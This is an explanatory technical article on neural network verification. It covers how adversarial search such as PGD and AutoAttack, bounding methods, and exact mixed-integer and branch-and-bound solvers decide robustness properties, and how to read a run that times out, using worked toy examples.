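# Adversarial search and exact solving in neural network verification: what a result means when the check times out

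## The question a verifier answers and the verdicts it can give

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove or refute statements about what a trained neural network does on every input in some region. Ordinary testing cannot settle such statements because it checks only chosen inputs, and the possible inputs are effectively infinite. Liu, Strong and colleagues warn in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that a network with good results on a large sample may still go wrong elsewhere. A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole region at once. Several research groups maintain verifiers and have competed in the yearly VNN-COMP since 2020.

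Verifiers are slow on hard questions, and many runs time out without a proof or a refutation. Whoever ordered the check then has to decide what to report. To interpret such a run, they need to know exactly what the question was and which answers the method can justify.

### Network, region, margin

Mathematically a network is a function f. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each class the image might belong to. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. In between are layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

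ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)

A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is active when it receives a positive number and inactive when it receives a negative one. The network is a plain linear function of its input as long as no unit switches state, so the difficulty of verifying it comes from the switching.

The region is the set of inputs the statement covers. For images, it is usually a small ball containing every image x′ within distance ε of a given image x₀. Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), so with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, each pixel can independently move up or down by as much as 0.1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also limits the ball to pixel values between 0 and 1, because real images have no values outside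 that range. This ball is geometrically a box, and for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels it has 784 dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to check individually.

What remains is the property, the thing that should be true of every input in the region. In the most common case the property is local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write it as a single number, the margin. If y is the correct class, then

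h(x) = the smallest value of f_y(x) − f_i(x) over all other classes i.

The margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. Where it is positive the network answers correctly, and an input with h(x) ≤ 0 breaks the property. (Conventions differ over ties. Zhou and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as a violation, while the constraint that Tjeng and colleagues write down for an adversarial example requires a rival to be strictly ahead.)

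Properties need not be about robustness. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that take five measurements, including the distance and relative speeds of two aircraft, and return one of five pieces of advice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) uses an ACAS Xu property as an example: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The region is a box of intervals on the five measurements, with no reference image. One can still define a margin that stays positive as long as some other piece of advice beats the forbidden one.

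### "For all", "there exists", and why UNSAT is good news

Put together, a network, a region and a property make up a query:

for all x in the region, h(x) > 0.

The negation of that statement is

there exists an x in the region with h(x) ≤ 0.

An x of this kind is a counterexample. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so a proof of one refutes the other. Most verifiers work on the second, and so do queries written in VNN-LIB, the standard query language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a list of conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, together with the question of whether some input meets them all. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if such an input exists and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if none does.

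The person who writes the query therefore has to describe the failure. In the competition, a robustness query lists every wrong class and is satisfied by an input in the box on which at least one of them overtakes the correct class. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds, and SAT means that the property is violated. Newcomers regularly expect the reverse. Cordeiro and colleagues list having to negate the property by hand among the weaknesses of the first version of VNN-LIB. Someone who negates it wrongly gets a correct verdict on a different property from the one they meant to check.

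The two forms of the question also differ in what counts as evidence. To show that a counterexample exists, it is enough to produce one, because anyone can run the network on it and look at the margin without trusting or understanding the program that found it. A claim that none exists has no evidence that is comparably easy to check. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, describe this difference using complexity theory. For ReLU classifiers, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly once it has the right evidence. Deciding whether the network is robust is coNP-complete, which means the same is true of its "no" answers.

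VNN-COMP's rules follow the same asymmetry. Nobody knows the true answer to most of the competition's queries in advance, so when one tool reports "holds" and another "violated", the organisers put the burden of proof on the second tool (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). That tool must provide its counterexample, which the organisers run through a fixed copy of the network software.

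### Three verdicts

A query ends in one of three verdicts:

- **Holds**: the verifier has proved the property for every input in the region (UNSAT).
- **Violated**: there is a counterexample (SAT).
- **Undecided**: neither has happened. Tools print "unknown" or "timeout".

An "undecided" verdict means that the run ended without an answer, though the property itself is either true or false. In the VNN-COMP competition, each instance consists of a property, a network and a timeout chosen by the benchmark's proposers. The timeouts in one benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes each. A correct answer earns ten points whether it proves or refutes the property, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. Limits outside the competition can be much shorter. The experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026)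 gave a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, 45 seconds for the main stage of each query and recorded unfinished queries as unknown. A longer limit could have resolved some of those queries as true or false.

### Sound and complete

A verification method is *sound* if its "holds" verdicts are always true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every query it accepts. Many complete verifiers are complete only for certain networks. For example, in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the French tool PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks and only "given enough time". Soundness is also a claim about the method as designed, and a bug in the program can break it.

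The terms "sound" and "complete" are used in slightly different ways in the literature. Liu and colleagues, like the definition above, tie soundness to "holds" alone. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound method's counterexamples to be genuine. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, borrow from program analysis, where a sound checker never misses a violation and a complete one never raises a false alarm. By that definition, a program that passes every network it fails to break would be complete, since it never rejects a good one, but badly unsound. When a tool's documentation says "complete", it is worth checking which definition it uses.

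Meng and colleagues also explain that it is hard for a verifier to be sound, complete and reasonably fast, because the underlying problem is NP-hard. Designers usually give up one of the three. Those who built early verifiers gave up speed, while many who built later ones gave up completeness to handle larger networks.

### What each kind of method can justify

All the methods can be described in terms of m, the smallest margin anywhere in the region. The property holds exactly when m is above zero. The value of m is unknown at the start, and the methods differ in whether they approach it from above or below.

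**Adversarial search** looks for a counterexample by trying inputs, usually guided by the network's gradients. The margin at each input it tries is an upper bound on m, and the search tries to lower that bound. If the bound reaches zero or less, the input that produced it is a counterexample and the property is violated. If the bound stays positive, the search has not proved the property, because an input it never tried may have a margin of zero or less.

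**A bounding method** encloses all the outputs that the region can produce in a larger set with a simpler shape, then uses that set to compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, so is m, and the property holds. If it is zero or negative, either the network fails somewhere in the region or the enclosure is so loose that it includes outputs the network never produces. The method cannot distinguish these cases. Tjeng and colleagues therefore describe such verifiers as able to certify only a fraction of the inputs that are robust.

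Liu and colleagues point out that a solver working with an enclosure may return "violated" merely because the enclosure extends beyond the permitted outputs, even though the property is true. Such a result comes without a counterexample and should be recorded as "undecided". An enclosure could in principle refute the property if it lay entirely outside the permitted outputs. But then every input in the region would be a counterexample, including the original image, and running the network once on that image would have shown the violation.

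**A complete verifier** tightens lower and upper bounds on the margin m until they determine its sign. In branch and bound, a common design described in the survey *SoK* (2020), the verifier stops with "verified" if the lower bound is positive and with "not verified" if the upper bound is zero or less. Otherwise, it splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each one. Enough splitting closes the gap between the bounds, but the number of pieces can grow enormously. If time runs out while the lower bound is still at or below zero and the upper bound is above it, the query remains undecided. Tjeng and colleagues say that complete verifiers under a time limit behave like incomplete ones. Complete verifiers can still answer more queries when given more time.

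| Method | Can justify "holds" | Can justify "violated" | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | no | yes, by showing the counterexample | undecided |
| Bounding method | yes, if its lower bound on the margin is positive | no | undecided |
| Complete verifier that finishes | yes | yes | does not arise |
| Complete verifier that times out | no | no | undecided |

One tool can play several of these roles. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, began its runs in the 2025 competition by searching a fixed number of simulated inputs. If that found no counterexample, it tried a loose enclosure, then a tighter one, and finally an exact analysis where possible. A user therefore needs to know which stage produced a result, not only which tool. This is especially important because NNV also offers a statistical method for larger networks. Kaulen and colleagues note that its guarantees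 are only probabilistic, which makes them weaker than "holds" as defined here.

When every query finishes, the verdicts give the classifier's exact robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it gets right under every allowed change. Tjeng and colleagues ran their complete verifier on a classifier of handwritten digits with ε = 0.1. The verifier found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others, so the classifier's robust accuracy was 95.62%.

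### Two small networks

A pair of networks small enough to work out by hand will serve as an example from here on. The input is a single number x, and the region is the interval from −1 to 1. Three ReLU units combine into

b(x) = ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7) + ReLU(x − 0.8)

and the margin is

h(x) = 0.5 − k·b(x),

where k is a fixed weight. The property is the usual one, that h(x) > 0 for every x in the region.

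Up to x = 0.6, all three units are inactive and b is zero. The first unit then activates, and b rises to 0.1 at x = 0.7. There the second unit activates with its factor of −2, and b falls at the same rate, reaching zero at x = 0.8. The third unit then cancels the slope, so b stays at zero. The largest value of b is therefore 0.1, and the smallest margin is 0.5 − 0.1·k.

With k = 4, the smallest margin is 0.1, so the property holds and a verifier reports UNSAT if it finishes. With k = 6, the smallest margin is −0.1, so the property fails, and x = 0.7 is a counterexample. The two networks agree on every input in the region except those between 0.6 and 0.8.

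## Searching for a counterexample, and what a failed search shows

Adversarial search is the least computationally demanding way to look for a counterexample. It only has to run the network and compute gradients, so it still works on networks that no complete verifier can handle. A search that finds nothing leaves the query undecided, so *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) does not count attacks among the techniques that can certify a network. A failed search can still be informative, to a degree that depends on the search method and the shape of the margin it had to explore.

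### Projected gradient descent

Most searches are some version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised as a test of image classifiers. The gradient of the margin, written ∇h(x), has one entry for each input coordinate, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as that coordinate increases. PGD uses the gradient to walk downhill:

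1. Pick a random starting point x₀ in the region.
2. Run the network at the current point xₜ. If h(xₜ) ≤ 0, stop, because xₜ is a counterexample.
3. Compute the gradient and move every coordinate by a fixed step size α in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. If a coordinate has left the region, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the step limit, then restart from a new random point. Give up when the restarts run out.

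Steps 3 and 4 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇h(xₜ)) )

where sign turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, and Π is the projection. Using only the sign suits a box-shaped region, since each pixel has its own allowance and a small move in one leaves no more room for the others. The projection just clips values. If a pixel starts at 0.95 and ε is 0.1, it may range from 0.85 to 1, and any value outside that range goes back to the nearer end. Each step costs one run of the network and one backward pass for the gradient, so fifty restarts of 100 steps cost about 5,000 of each.

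Mądry and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign because they increase a loss instead of decreasing the margin. Their loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so the loss grows as that probability falls. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simpler attack, takes only one large step from the original image.

To check whether more restarts would find anything new, Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points would be. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

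*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits the same paper with popularising "robust accuracy" as a name for accuracy under a PGD attack. This measure counts every image on which the search failed as robust, so it can be higher than the robust accuracy defined in the previous section, but never lower.

### The search on the two example networks

A search on the violated network from the previous section (k = 6) uses a step size of 0.01 and starts at a random point, in this example x = 0.62. The margin there is 0.38 and falls as x increases, so the search moves right. After seven steps it reaches x = 0.69, where the margin is −0.04, and stops with a counterexample. Every start between 0.6 and 0.8 leads to a counterexample. A search that starts at x = 0.3 never moves, because the margin there is flat at 0.5 and the gradient is zero.

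The interval from 0.6 to 0.8 is a tenth of the region, so one random start succeeds with probability 0.1. Ten starts all fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and fifty all fail with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

On the network where the property holds (k = 4), no start leads to a counterexample. Starts between 0.6 and 0.8 move to the bottom of the dip, where the margin is still about 0.1. The others are on the flat part and don't move, so their margin stays at 0.5. On either network, all ten starts land on the flat part 35% of the time. When that happens on both, the two logs are identical, with ten runs, no movement and a lowest margin of 0.5.

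Suppose someone has one of these networks, thinks each equally likely, and hears only that the search failed. The probability that the network is the one with a counterexample drops from 50% to 26% after ten failed starts, and to 0.5% after fifty. A failed search is therefore evidence that no counterexample exists, and the evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to find one that did exist. That probability of success is easy to calculate here because we know the width of the dip, which nobody knows for a real network.

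Plain random sampling does surprisingly well on the violated network. The margin is zero or below between about 0.683 and 0.717, which is one sixtieth of the region. Two hundred random points take about as many network runs as ten PGD starts of twenty steps each, and the probability that they all miss this interval is 3.5%. PGD misses it ten times as often because most of its steps don't move the point.

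Both methods become less likely to find a violation as the number of inputs grows, if the dip stays narrow in every direction. Suppose a network has five inputs, each between −1 and 1, and its margin is flat unless all five lie between 0.6 and 0.8. A random start lands in that region with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so a search with fifty restarts succeeds about once in 2,000 searches. If the violating inputs take up one sixtieth of the range in each coordinate, a random sample hits them about once in 778 million tries. Real networks are seldom this flat. Mądry and colleagues' runs made progress from random starts throughout the ball, in hundreds of dimensions or more, because the loss had a usable slope there.

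### Properties other than robustness

PGD can search for violations of any property that can be expressed as a margin that is zero or less exactly where the property fails. The margin described earlier works for the ACAS Xu property, but the network's five inputs have different units, so it makes sense to scale each input's step to the width of its interval. When a failure involves several conditions, the search should lower the smallest of their margins if any one condition is enough, or the largest if all must occur together.

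Meng and colleagues also mention fairness and monotonicity, properties that compare the network's outputs on two inputs. For example, a credit score should not fall when income rises and everything else stays the same. The search adjusts a pair of applicants who differ only in income, looking for a case where the one with the higher income gets the lower score. For a fairness property, the two applicants might differ only in sex. Sex has no useful gradient, so the search tries each of its values and applies gradient steps to the other inputs.

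Some attacks, such as Carlini–Wagner and Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), look for the smallest change that alters the answer instead of searching a fixed region. The size of the smallest such change is the decision boundary distance, and any change an attack finds gives an upper bound on it. One successful run refutes robustness at every ε at least as large as the change it found.

### Why searches miss counterexamples

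Flat regions are one cause of failure, and the choice of loss can create them. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any of the network's answers. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

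Searching on the margin avoids most of this trouble because the margin does not saturate. Croce and Hein also divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores does not change the result. They call this ratio, with its sign reversed, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under their improved PGD attack was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0% with a version of the DLR loss that targets particular wrong classes.

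A search can also miss a counterexample because its steps are too large. On the violated example network with α = 0.1, a search that starts at 0.62 jumps to 0.72, where the margin is 0.02, then back to 0.62, and repeats this forever, stepping over the violating inputs each time. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If too few steps have helped, or the best value has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. Without Auto-PGD's momentum term, a search with a step of 0.05 still cycles, now between 0.72 and 0.67, but a step of 0.025 takes it from 0.72 to 0.695, which is a counterexample.

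With cross-entropy loss, the best ordinary PGD variant lowered average accuracy across 43 models to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.00%. Switching the ordinary variant to a margin loss lowered it to 50.42%, so changing the loss reduced accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

Gradients can also be large and still point the wrong way. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image make the scores jump. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) plotted the defence's margin along a random direction and saw plateaus with sudden jumps between them, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient describes only the current plateau. They recovered the overall slope by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image.

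Tramèr and colleagues also describe losses that are poor proxies for success, so even a perfect optimiser could reach the best value without finding a counterexample. Some counterexamples sit in very small basins, like the dip at 0.7. Zhou and colleagues planted hidden counterexamples like these for SoundnessBench.

### Defences that passed weak attacks

These failures have a long record in research on adversarial defences, which are changes to a network or its training meant to make it robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented, without proof, as robust against attackers with full access to the network. Seven worked largely by depriving attackers of useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven completely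 and the other partially.

Their methods depended on what had made the gradient unreliable. If a defence contained a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values, they ran the network unchanged but used a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients. If it added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. If it ran a long optimisation loop on each image, gradients could vanish or explode, so they proposed searching over different variables to avoid the loop.

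By 2020, almost every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen such defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them with well-known techniques. Their results on one ensemble, a group of networks trained to differ from one another, show how much reported accuracy can depend on the attacker's settings. The original paper reported 48% accuracy after ten attack steps. Without changing the networks, Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 20% and 10% by raising the number of steps to 50 and then 250, and to 7% by repeating the attack three times per image. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to zero.

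| Defence | Accuracy reported under attack | Accuracy after the new attack | New attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
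| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

These examples are not a random sample of networks, because defences are unusually likely to have bad gradients and some of these were built to have them. Some robustness claims also held up. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness figures for two of the nine defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains the network on the counterexamples that PGD finds. Croce and Hein later attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with four methods, and its accuracy fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

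### Attack suites

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for every model. The first two attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the targeted DLR loss to try to reach each of nine wrong classes in turn. The third is FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

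Combining attacks helps because they fail on different models and different images. In tests of 49 models, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD did 89 percentage points worse than the best attack on one model, and Square Attack did 70 points worse on another. Two attacks with similar scores may also break different images. One model kept about 29% to 30% accuracy under each of the two strongest attacks but 26.93% under the whole AutoAttack suite. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of the 49 models. The gap was more than 10 points for thirteen models, including eight where it was more than 30. Other researchers combine more attacks; Marro and Lombardi used seven to estimate distances to the decision boundary.

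Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack, and their results support that caution. On a k-Winners-Take-All model with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, FAB found no counterexample, while the full suite reduced accuracy to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on another model with the same defence. The comparison is rough because the two models' reported accuracies differ slightly, but the gap is large.

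For one classifier of handwritten digits, the developers had proved that at least 93.32% of test images were robust, and the AutoAttack suite failed to break 93.96%. The true share of robust images must lie between the two, which leaves only 0.64% of the images undecided.

AutoAttack is still the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it the de facto standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse set of attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites the inclusion of Square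 Attack as a reason to trust that masked gradients have not inflated the results. This is reasonable but limited evidence, since the k-Winners-Take-All model had also been tested with Square Attack.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with an accompanying testing tool, describes the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established robust training method, can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. Ordinary attacks may therefore make a model look more robust than it is, even if its developer never meant to obstruct them. The review also cites work on defences that clean each image with a generative model before classifying it, which found that faulty gradients had made these defences look stronger than they were. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors* adds that newer single attacks can outperform the whole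 suite.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats two older criticisms of AutoAttack, that it alters images so much that its attacks are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The first criticism is relevant to whether a real attacker would succeed unnoticed, but not to a verification query, where a counterexample counts even if the change is easy to detect.

### Reporting a failed search

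"We attacked the network and found nothing" could describe ten PGD steps or a month of work by an expert. To judge it, a reader needs to know:

- the network, the region and the property, stated precisely enough for someone else to repeat the search;
- which attacks ran and what loss each one used;
- the step size, the number of steps and restarts, and whether more of them still changed the result;
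- what the evaluators did to adapt the search to this model, especially if it contains randomness, rounding or several combined networks;
- the lowest margin found on each query, and how many starts made any progress.

An evaluation that runs several attacks should count an image as broken if any of them broke it, as AutoAttack does. Athalye and colleagues recommend this because separate accuracies for each attack don't show how many images at least one attack broke. They also regard tight limits on the attacker's computation as meaningless, since a model is no more robust if each counterexample takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

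Adaptation is the hardest item to assess. Tramèr and colleagues maintain that nobody can automate it, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. There are some useful checks, though. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks that have it.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples that gradient search misses.
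- A larger ε does not make attacks more successful.
- Attacks still fail on some images when there is no limit on the change.

The last two are easy to test by repeating the search at several values of ε. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of the error-correcting codes because the paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that size can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no ten-class classifier could be that robust across a balanced test set.

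A model that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises the habit of treating the five signs as a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had never claimed that the signs were conclusive.

A useful report on the k = 4 network might read: "PGD on the margin, 50 random starts, up to 100 steps of 0.01; no counterexample; lowest margin about 0.1, near x = 0.7; 45 starts did not move." The verdict is "undecided". The 45 starts that did not move show that the gradient was zero over most of the region, so the search provided little information there beyond the margins at its starting points.

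## Deciding the question exactly, and why solvers run out of time

An exact method has to account for every input in the region, including those on flat stretches where a gradient search makes no progress. This is possible because a ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches between active and inactive. Once a solver has fixed the state of every unit, it only has to solve a linear program, which means minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Linear programs can be solved quickly, but there can be too many ways to fix the units.

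### One ReLU as four inequalities

Tjeng and colleagues hand the whole query to a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program for linear problems in which some variables may take only whole-number values. The layers' multiplications and additions are linear already, so only the ReLUs need translating. Let z be the number a unit receives and y = max(0, z) its output, and suppose z stays between l and u for every input in the region. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always inactive and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always active and y = z. Otherwise the unit is undecided ("unstable" in most papers), and the solver gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

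y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. So the constraints allow only an inactive unit (a = 0) or an active one (a = 1).

In the example networks, the first unit receives z = x − 0.6, which runs from −1.6 to 0.4. Its last two constraints are y₁ ≤ 0.4·a₁ and y₁ ≤ x − 0.6 + 1.6·(1 − a₁). The other two units get constraints of the same form. To ask for a counterexample, one adds

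0.5 − k(y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃) ≤ 0.

For k = 6, one solution to this system is x = 0.7, y₁ = 0.1 and a₁ = 1, with all other variables zero. For k = 4 there is no solution, and the solver has to prove that.

It first relaxes the problem by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. As *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) explains, this turns the query into a linear program whose optimal value is a lower bound on the margin. The bound is loose because a relaxed unit can output more than a ReLU would. At z = 0 the first unit should output 0, but a₁ = 0.8 lets it output up to 0.32. In general, y can lie anywhere in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). On the example networks the relaxed problem gives lower bounds of −1.54 for k = 4 and −2.56 for k = 6, while the true smallest margins are 0.1 and −0.1.

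Tighter values of l and u shrink the triangle. Several earlier mixed-integer verifiers replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For the first unit, M would be 1.6, and the relaxed output at z = 0 could reach 0.8, twice the largest value the unit can actually produce. When Tjeng and colleagues used these looser bounds in their verifier, the mean time per image on a small classifier of handwritten digits rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600. Their verifier first computes rough bounds for each unit, then solves linear programs for tighter ones only where the rough bounds leave the unit undecided.

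Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, came instead from work on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). SMT solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for some part of mathematics, in this case linear arithmetic. Reluplex extended the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. It treated z and y as separate variables, found values that satisfied the linear constraints, and then repaired pairs that broke y = max(0, z). It split a unit into its two cases only when repairs kept failing. The original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and Kaulen and colleagues note that some never finished. Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change to a digit.

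### Branch and bound

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that earlier exact methods were special cases of one family of algorithms. A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a list of open pieces, which at first contains only the whole query, and works through it as follows:

1. Take an open piece and compute a lower bound on its margin with a bounding method.
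2. If the bound is positive, the property holds on this piece. Close it.
3. If not, run the real network on the input that looked worst to the bounding method. If the margin there is zero or less, stop with "violated".
4. Otherwise the alarm was false. Split the piece in two and put both halves on the list.
5. When the list is empty, stop with "holds".

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work through a small example in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output plus 2.5 must stay positive. The bounding method returned a lower bound of −2.7 for the whole region, but the input it proposed as a counterexample satisfied the property. Splitting one ReLU gave two pieces with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, and both proposed counterexamples were again false. Splitting those gave four pieces with bounds of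 0.23, 0.24, −0.75 and −2. The first two were proved. The third would have needed more splitting, but the fourth contained a real counterexample, so the run ended after seven calls to the bounding method. Five calls would have been enough if the verifier had split the −2.65 piece first.

Two common ways to split are to halve the range of an input, or to take an undecided ReLU and create one piece where it is active and one where it is inactive. Input splitting works well when the network has few inputs. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu measurements once gives 32 boxes, whereas halving each pixel of a handwritten digit gives 2⁷⁸⁴. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only ReLUs. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

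ReLU splitting is also guaranteed to finish. If n units are undecided, splitting on all of them produces at most 2ⁿ pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a linear program can settle each one exactly. The order in which a verifier splits units greatly affects how long this takes. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solved up to 57% more queries by choosing units more carefully.

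### The two example networks, solved

Interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Over the region from −1 to 1, the three units' outputs range from 0 to 0.4, 0 to 0.3 and 0 to 0.2. The upper bound on b combines the highest first and third outputs with the lowest second one, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The lower bound is −2 · 0.3 = −0.6. The margin 0.5 − k·b lies between −1.9 and 2.9 for k = 4, and between −3.1 and 4.1 for k = 6. Both ranges include zero, so both queries are undecided. The ranges are far too wide because no single x makes the first unit output 0.4 and the second output 0.

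Suppose the verifier now splits the region at the points where the units switch, starting with 0.6. To the left of 0.6, all three units are inactive and the margin is exactly 0.5, so that piece is verified for both networks. To the right, the first unit is always active, but the intervals for the three outputs are the same as before, so the bounds on the margin don't change and the lower bounds are still −1.9 and −3.1. A run that stops here has verified 80% of the region for each network but decided neither query.

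The next split, at 0.7, gives different results for the networks. Between 0.6 and 0.7 only the first unit is active, and the margin falls in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.1·k. For k = 4 it ends at 0.1, so the verifier closes the piece. For k = 6 it ends at −0.1, and running the network once at x = 0.7 confirms the counterexample. The k = 6 query is then finished, although the verifier has not examined the inputs above 0.7. The k = 4 query must continue with a split at 0.8.

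| Piece | Active units | b(x) | Smallest margin, k = 4 | Smallest margin, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.6 | none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | first | x − 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | first and second | 0.8 − x | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | all three | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Interval arithmetic alone would not settle the last two pieces for k = 4, even though no unit switches inside them. Between 0.8 and 1, it treats the three outputs as independent and bounds the margin between −1.1 and 2.1. A verifier that keeps the formulas can add them up. The sum (x − 0.6) − 2(x − 0.7) + (x − 0.8) is zero for every x, so the margin is 0.5.

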